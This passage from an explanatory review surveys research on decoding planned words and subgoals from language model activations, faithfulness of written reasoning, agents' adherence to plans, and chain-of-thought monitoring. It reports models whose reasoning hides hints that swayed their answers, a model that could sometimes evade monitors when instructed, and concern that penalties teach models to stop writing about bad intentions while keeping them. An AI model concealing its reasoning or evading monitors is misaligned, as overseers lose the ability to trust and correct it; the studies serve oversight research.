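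The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. This kind of injection had an effect only at the line break. After a line ending in "light", for example, the model wrote about a meadow's "verdant green" instead of a peaceful night. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so these injections show that the model can write towards a word it would not have chosen. The suppression experiment is better evidence that it normally relies on the planned word. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

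Other models may rely less on this kind of plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui decoded the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, and more clearly in larger models. But when they patched the activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report in *What's the plan?* that steering could change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models. The two results are compatible because strong steering can control a model along a direction that it doesn't normally use.

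Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, combined reading and changing in Claude models. They read the activations with the Jacobian lens. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, which ended in "coming fight". They then exchanged "fight" for "light" in the state z. If V contains the lens vectors of the two words, the exchange is

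c = V⁺z

z′ = z + V(swap(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V and c gives the strengths of the two words. Strengths of 3 for "fight" and 0 for "light" become 0 and 3, while everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same. The line now ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, which is what we would expect if the model had been writing towards "fight".

Gurnee and colleagues tested the method more broadly on questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, a model must first identify the animal as a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the expected answer in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

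Combinations of up to about 25 lens vectors account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, but this part has a large effect on behaviour. In a larger set of 90 prompts, swapping only the lens part of an intermediate concept changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of cases, which dropped to 6% when the researchers held the lens part fixed.

But the lens can miss information that controls what a model writes. Asked to continue a passage with a fixed line width, the model broke its lines at about the right column, yet the lens readings showed no character counts. Swapping the lens vectors that represent counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When asked directly for the count, the model used numbers that the lens could read. A researcher might find no plan for the line length because the task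 did not require the model to put it into words.

A single token can express a planned rhyme, but a plan such as "compare the two treatments" takes several. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to longer phrases by ranking a list of candidates. One of its checks keeps the candidates fixed and swaps in the hidden state from another text. If the ranking doesn't change, it reflects the candidates rather than the hidden state.

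### Asking questions about activations

A more flexible decoder answers questions such as "What will the model do next?" The LatentQA method trains a language model to do this. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers prompt the target model to take on some attribute, save its activations, and pair them with a question and answer about that attribute. Another language model writes the prompts, questions and answers. The decoder learns to answer the questions from the activations.

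Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider mixture of about a million examples. Their decoder, or oracle, is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains the number of the layer, a placeholder for each saved activation v, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, they add each activation to the state h at its placeholder, scaled to the same length as h:

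h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The training tasks include answering questions about a system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the saved activations. The prediction task is the closest to reading a plan, but half of its texts are pretraining-style data that the target model did not write. The oracle is rewarded for correctly guessing how the text continued, whether or not the target's activations indicated that continuation.

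In one test, researchers had trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another test, it correctly identified the hidden instruction a model was following in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrongly and gives an answer even when its confidence is low.

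Later work describes other kinds of error. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of the published Qwen3 oracles in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, where the activation contains a concept but the oracle does not report it. An oracle's answer that the model has no hidden goal is therefore a weaker finding than an answer that names a goal, which a researcher can at least follow up.

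Decoders that need no training have problems too. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), researchers inserted a document's averaged activations into a blank prompt. When asked for the topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When prompted to continue an abstract, it produced text with a weak trace of the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

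### Guessing instead of reading

A decoder that is itself a language model can give the right answer without reading a plan. If the activations reveal that a text is about migraines, the decoder can guess that the next paragraph will discuss triggers, because articles on migraines often do.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested how often such guesses are right, using questions from earlier evaluations, such as what the currency is of a country named in the input. Their baseline was an ordinary copy of the model that saw the input text and the question but no activations. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over six kinds of question.

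| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder trained with the LatentQA method | 64 | 61 |
| Activations inserted without training | 38 | 27 |
| Text only | 64 | 68 |

The activations gave no advantage on average. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This method matched the trained decoder on most of the tasks. A decoder could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge, a confound known as text inversion.

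To separate the target model's knowledge from the decoder's, the researchers trained the target model on facts about invented people that the decoder had never seen. The decoder named a person's country correctly in 72% of cases when the country suited the person's name. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%, and the decoder gave the original, more stereotypical answers more often than the shuffled ones. It was never right when both the names and the facts came from fantasy.

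In the reverse test, only the decoder had learned the fantasy facts. If it had read the target accurately, it should have scored zero, but it produced the "correct" facts in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but guessing alone is hard to reconcile with a rate of 45%.

The failures on the shuffled facts are more ambiguous, because a model may retrieve someone's favourite food only when asked about it, in which case the activations at the name don't contain it. On a similar shuffled dataset, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles reached about 14% for open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, so reading facts that the text does not suggest is possible but unreliable.

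### Controls for a decoded plan

These experiments suggest that the first control for a plan reading should be a text-only guesser, a model with the same training as the decoder that sees the text so far and predicts what comes next. It should be able to make the same general guesses as the decoder but lack the target model's particular habits. The target itself shouldn't be the guesser, because it can always recompute its hidden states from the text, and rewriting the paragraph from the full context did far better than either ParaScope.

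The text-only guesser is the most informative comparison when the plan differs from what the context suggests. Researchers could train a target model to end its health articles with a paragraph about monster trucks, then read its state just before that paragraph. A decoder that guesses from the topic would predict more health advice. The secret-word test has the same structure, so its 21% is more meaningful than a much higher score on questions that can be answered from the text.

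Another control changes the plan while the text stays the same. In the soldier couplet, researchers could replace the planned word "fight" with "light" in the model's activations, then ask an oracle how the line will end. An answer of "fight" would suggest that the oracle had inferred the ending from the first line or missed the change. If the oracle answered "light" and the model then wrote "light", the answer would have matched both the changed plan and the model's output.

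Even a decoder that passes these tests may invent details. Natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, are intended to enforce accuracy. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, one copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy has to rebuild the activation from that description. The method also addresses omission, because a description that leaves out too much makes the activation hard to rebuild.

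Training a model to describe activations so that a second copy can reconstruct them does not prevent false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that with more training, the descriptions became more useful for predicting what a model would do but also contained more unsupported details. Lek, Xia and colleagues then trained the second copy to model the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single one. This kept the gain in usefulness, and unsupported details increased more slowly.

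*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether scoring can identify the correct description of an activation. The true description scored better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. A substitute model did the scoring, so some of the errors may come from that model. Still, a monitor that relied on such scores could reliably reject a description of the wrong conversation, but would often accept one with a false detail, such as Cologne instead of Toronto.

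## Written subgoals put to the same tests

A researcher could avoid decoders altogether by having the model write down its plan, such as "first find the key". Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and many agents list their steps before they act. But a written plan needs the same three tests as a decoded state, because it may not match what the model's hidden state holds, may have no effect on what the agent does, or may leave out something important.

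A written subgoal is always part of the input to later computation, because a language model generates each word from the text it has already written. This is an advantage over a subgoal found by a probe, which may be a copy that no later computation uses. However, the model may still give the written subgoal almost no weight.

### Planted hints

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model switches to C. Over many runs, they can measure

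effect of the hint = P(C | hint) − P(C | no hint)

If the hint makes C much more likely but the written reasoning discusses only the question, the reasoning leaves out a cause of the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) cites Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) for this kind of omission. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found related problems on ordinary prompts without planted hints. Some models had systematic biases that never appeared in their written reasoning, and some used plainly illogical shortcuts.

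More recent results depend heavily on which text one reads, since many reasoning models produce a long thinking text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 exam questions with misleading hints. It examined the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted wrong answer. The two texts diverged in 55.4% of these cases, with rates ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports the percentage of cases in which each text acknowledged the hint for three of the most extreme models.

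| Model | Thinking text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8 | 5.3 |

Readers would usually learn about the hint from the thinking text, but almost never from the answer alone. These rates are approximate because they come from keyword matching, which might also count thinking text that mentions the hint in order to reject it. The 10,506 cases probably include some where the model would have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint.

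Even when the hint clearly matters, it may not have caused any particular false sentence. *Thought Branches* restarts the model from different points in its reasoning and compares the resulting answers. This can show whether the hint acts mainly at one step or slightly biases many. If it slightly biases many, every sentence could be defensible even though the reasoning as a whole was biased.

A hint test also covers only the cause that the researchers planted, just as a probe can find only the subgoals on its list of labels.

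### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Hints test what the text omits, but researchers can also test whether the model uses the text by cutting it short or changing it, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023. In Carmen's problem, for example, the written solution adds 30 minutes of crosswords to 40 minutes of sudokus and gets 70. Researchers could change "3 × 10 = 30" to "3 × 10 = 40" and let the model continue.

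| What the model writes next | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 40 + 40 = 80 | It used the written step |
| 30 + 40 = 70, without comment | It got the 30 from somewhere else, such as the question |
| A correction, then 70 | It read the step and noticed the mistake |

The last two rows have the same final answer, so a study that scores only answers would wrongly count the third row as evidence that the model ignores its text.

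In the studies of hidden reasoning steps, swapping or cutting written reasoning often changed the answer, so the text mattered. But cutting text also removes the hidden states computed at each written word, which the model can use when producing later words. The answer might depend more on this extra computation than on the content of the text. Comparing a paraphrase, which keeps the content, with irrelevant text of the same length, which keeps only the room for computation, would help separate these explanations.

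*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) works in the opposite direction, looking for a decision, such as whether to call a tool, in the hidden state before the written reasoning begins. It then suppresses or injects that signal and examines how the reasoning changes. If the model argues fluently for whichever decision the researchers injected, its text is at least partly a rationalisation. The text would still be input to later steps, so a rationalisation can affect behaviour too.

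### Whether agents follow a plan

An agent's plan is easier to check than a chain of reasoning because it makes predictions about actions. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied SWE-agent, a system in which a language model fixes bugs in real software. Its instructions contain a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. Liu and colleagues removed, shortened, extended, reordered or repeated this plan, and analysed 21,120 runs with four language models. They score compliance as

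compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carries out, and order is the share that first occur in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that reproduces the bug before looking at the code, but otherwise follows the plan, scores (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

A high score doesn't show that the plan caused the behaviour. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small still went through the same four phases in most runs. The result without the plan is a baseline, like the majority-class rate for a probe, because it shows how well the plan matches what the model would have done anyway. When they told Devstral-small to patch the code before reproducing the bug, it still reproduced the bug first.

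The plan did have some influence. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently when the plan left out the reproduction phase than when they had no plan. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan less closely than the others, yet removing the plan substantially reduced the number of bugs it fixed, so a written plan can affect an agent that doesn't follow it closely.

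People wrote those plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three language models wrote their own plans for simulated household tasks, web tasks and software bug fixes. Each model then acted one step at a time with its plan in the prompt. An automatic checker counted a plan as followed if every step it could score appeared in order, with extra actions allowed in between.

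Oota and colleagues summarise the result as 22% to 45% of runs on three of their four benchmarks, but their table includes a value of 12.1% for Gemma-4-26B on software bugs. On the fourth benchmark, WebArena, the range is 42% to 68% in the table but narrower and higher in the text.

They also found that agents follow longer plans less often. Some of this is unavoidable, because a longer plan has more steps that can go wrong. If an agent is equally likely to miss each step, we can estimate how often it follows plans of 6 or 7 steps from how often it follows plans of 4 or 5. The table gives these estimates for the household tasks, in percent.

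| Model | Followed, 4–5 steps | Followed, 6–7 steps | Estimate for 6–7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 36.5 | 9.5 | 23 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 49.6 | 4.8 | 36 |

The number of steps is enough to explain the decline for DeepSeek-V4. The other two models do much worse than the estimate, so they seem to lose track of longer plans, or to write longer plans for tasks that are harder to carry out.

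All these percentages depend on what counts as following a plan. On 100 household runs, the checker agreed with two human judges at κ = 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges agreed with each other at only 0.35. Liu and colleagues reached 0.99, but their task was to assign single actions to four broad phases. A written subgoal needs no trained decoder, but somebody still has to decide which actions fulfil it. Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake, since an agent that was planning to find a key should skip that step if the door is already open.

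Having a plan in the prompt made little difference to success. With a plan, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 44.0% to 48.0% on household tasks and fell from 38.4% to 36.0% on software bugs. When a separate program divided each household task into subgoals and enforced them, the rate was 84.0%. That program also splits the work among several workers, so following the plan may account for only part of the gain.

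A more direct way to test whether the agent uses its written plan would be to replace the plan with one it wrote for a different but equally possible route, then count how often it takes the new route. As a control, the original plan would be replaced with a reworded copy.

### Monitoring written reasoning in 2026

Developers also use written reasoning for oversight. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and judges whether the model that wrote it misbehaved. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which concerns the link from the model's computation to its text, from monitorability, which concerns the link from the text to the monitor. A text could reveal that a model intends to cheat on a test while giving a poor account of how it solves the problems.

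In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues used a language model to rate chains of thought for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to produce the same output. They found high monitorability in several frontier models. Coverage is one way to measure omission, but a complete and convincing rationalisation would also score well, because a person could use it to reach the answer even if the model reached it differently.

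The outlook was worse a year later. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all described increased difficulties with their newest models. They list five conditions for monitoring to work. The model must write out its reasoning and need it for complex tasks, people must be able to read that reasoning, the reasoning must reflect the actual computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the text must reveal something that the model's actions don't. Each developer reports on some but not all of these conditions.

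The most detailed evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, which states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used three kinds of test. In one, researchers change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. In another, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took on a task with few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires a certain theorem. This is the closest of the three to checking a written subgoal. In the third, the monitor predicts a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score combines the monitor's accuracy on positive and negative cases:

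score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that always raises an alarm has a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0.

Monitors that saw only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when the two models' reasoning was equally long, but remained in some tests. In one set of health questions, an added cue shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. In the same test, Astra mentioned the cue in its final answers more often than Sol did, the reverse of the pattern in the open-weight models. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol overall, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra.

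OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured abilities that could make the text less informative.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Maths time horizon without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Followed instructions about the form of its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same ability, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

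The time horizon describes how difficult a problem the model can solve about half the time. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its time horizon. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal reasoning it needed to write out.

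The increase in the time horizon weakens the advantage that written text seemed to have at the start. A model always receives its own text as input, but the less it needs to write, the less its text can reveal about how it works. Similarly, the larger models with hidden reasoning steps could often answer from the question and ignore those steps. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped layers, as Huginn does, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this.

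### Written and decoded subgoals compared

| Question | Written subgoal | Decoded subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| How do researchers obtain it? | They read the text | They train or apply a decoder, often with labels |
| Does it match what the model holds? | Planted hints reveal some mismatches | Baselines show whether the decoder is guessing |
| Does the model use it? | The text reaches later steps, and editing it measures the effect | The state may be an idle copy, so researchers have to change it |
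| What does it omit? | Whatever the model did not write | Whatever the labels or the decoder's vocabulary do not cover |
| What is the typical false reading? | A plausible rationalisation | The decoder's own inference |

Written subgoals and probes differ most in what they omit. If a model heads for the door while writing about the key, its text won't mention the door, but a probe trained on both destinations might detect that it is heading there. A written plan, however, can mention a subgoal that no researcher thought to label, such as asking another player for help.

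Training also affects written subgoals and probes differently. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising certain content in the reasoning can teach a model to stop writing about a bad intention without giving up the intention. The penalty would then make the written subgoals less accurate. Penalising a probe's output might have a similar effect, but a probe that isn't used in training creates no such pressure.

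Written subgoals and plans read from hidden states should meet the same standard. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) requires that the representation of a planned word cause the model to write that word and, for backward planning, influence the words that lead up to it. For example, if a model is about to write "is Austin", a representation of "Austin" has to help produce the "is". By the same standard, a written subgoal such as "find the key" should affect the agent's route to the key as well as whether it picks the key up.

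### Text and hidden state in the same model

Several studies compare what a model writes with what a probe reads from its activations, but they concern answers, judgements and beliefs rather than subgoals. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with three methods: a probe on the activations, a monitor that reads the written reasoning, and truncation, which forces the model to answer early. The probe could identify the final answer far earlier than the monitor, especially on easy questions from the MMLU exam. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on the harder GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, so much of the text on easy questions wasn't needed to reach the answer.

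However, some of the text did reflect the model's internal reasoning. The model backtracked or announced a sudden insight almost only in responses where the probe's reading also shifted substantially.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) asked models whether candidate answers to planning problems were valid, and trained a linear probe on their hidden states to make the same judgement. The probe was right 66% of the time, and the models' outputs were right 50% of the time. The reported figures imply the following division of the samples, in percent.

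| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34 | 32 |
| Probe wrong | 16 | 18 |

The study calls the 32% of samples where the probe was right and the output wrong "externalization failure", which implies that the model had the right judgement but failed to express it. But if the probe's correctness were unrelated to the output's, this would still happen in 0.66 × 0.50 = 33% of samples, close to the observed share. The overall figures therefore show that the hidden states contain useful information, but not that the models had already formed the judgement. Individual tasks may differ, since the probe reached 88% on one of them.

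*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a difference in the same direction in games, where probes on the models' hidden states estimated unobserved variables, such as the opponent's type, more accurately than the models did when asked for their beliefs. A probe on the raw observations stayed near chance for the opponent's type, so the type was easier to predict from the hidden states than from the observations. But the probes were trained on the true values, and the stated beliefs were not fitted to them. Training a second small classifier to predict the true values from the stated beliefs would make the comparison fairer.

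A grid world would suit the same comparison for subgoals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* already decodes a map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations before the model starts its written reasoning. Researchers could add a choice between a key and a door, have the model write which it will visit first, and train a probe to predict that choice from its activations. Cases where the written answer and the probe's prediction disagree would be informative, because the agent's next moves would show which was right.

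If researchers change "key" to "door" in the text, the model recomputes its hidden states from the new word, so this edit alone can't separate the text's influence from that of the states. To test the text's influence apart from a particular state, they would have to edit the word and then restore that state from the original run. To test the state, they would leave the text unchanged and patch in the state from a run in which the agent chose the door.
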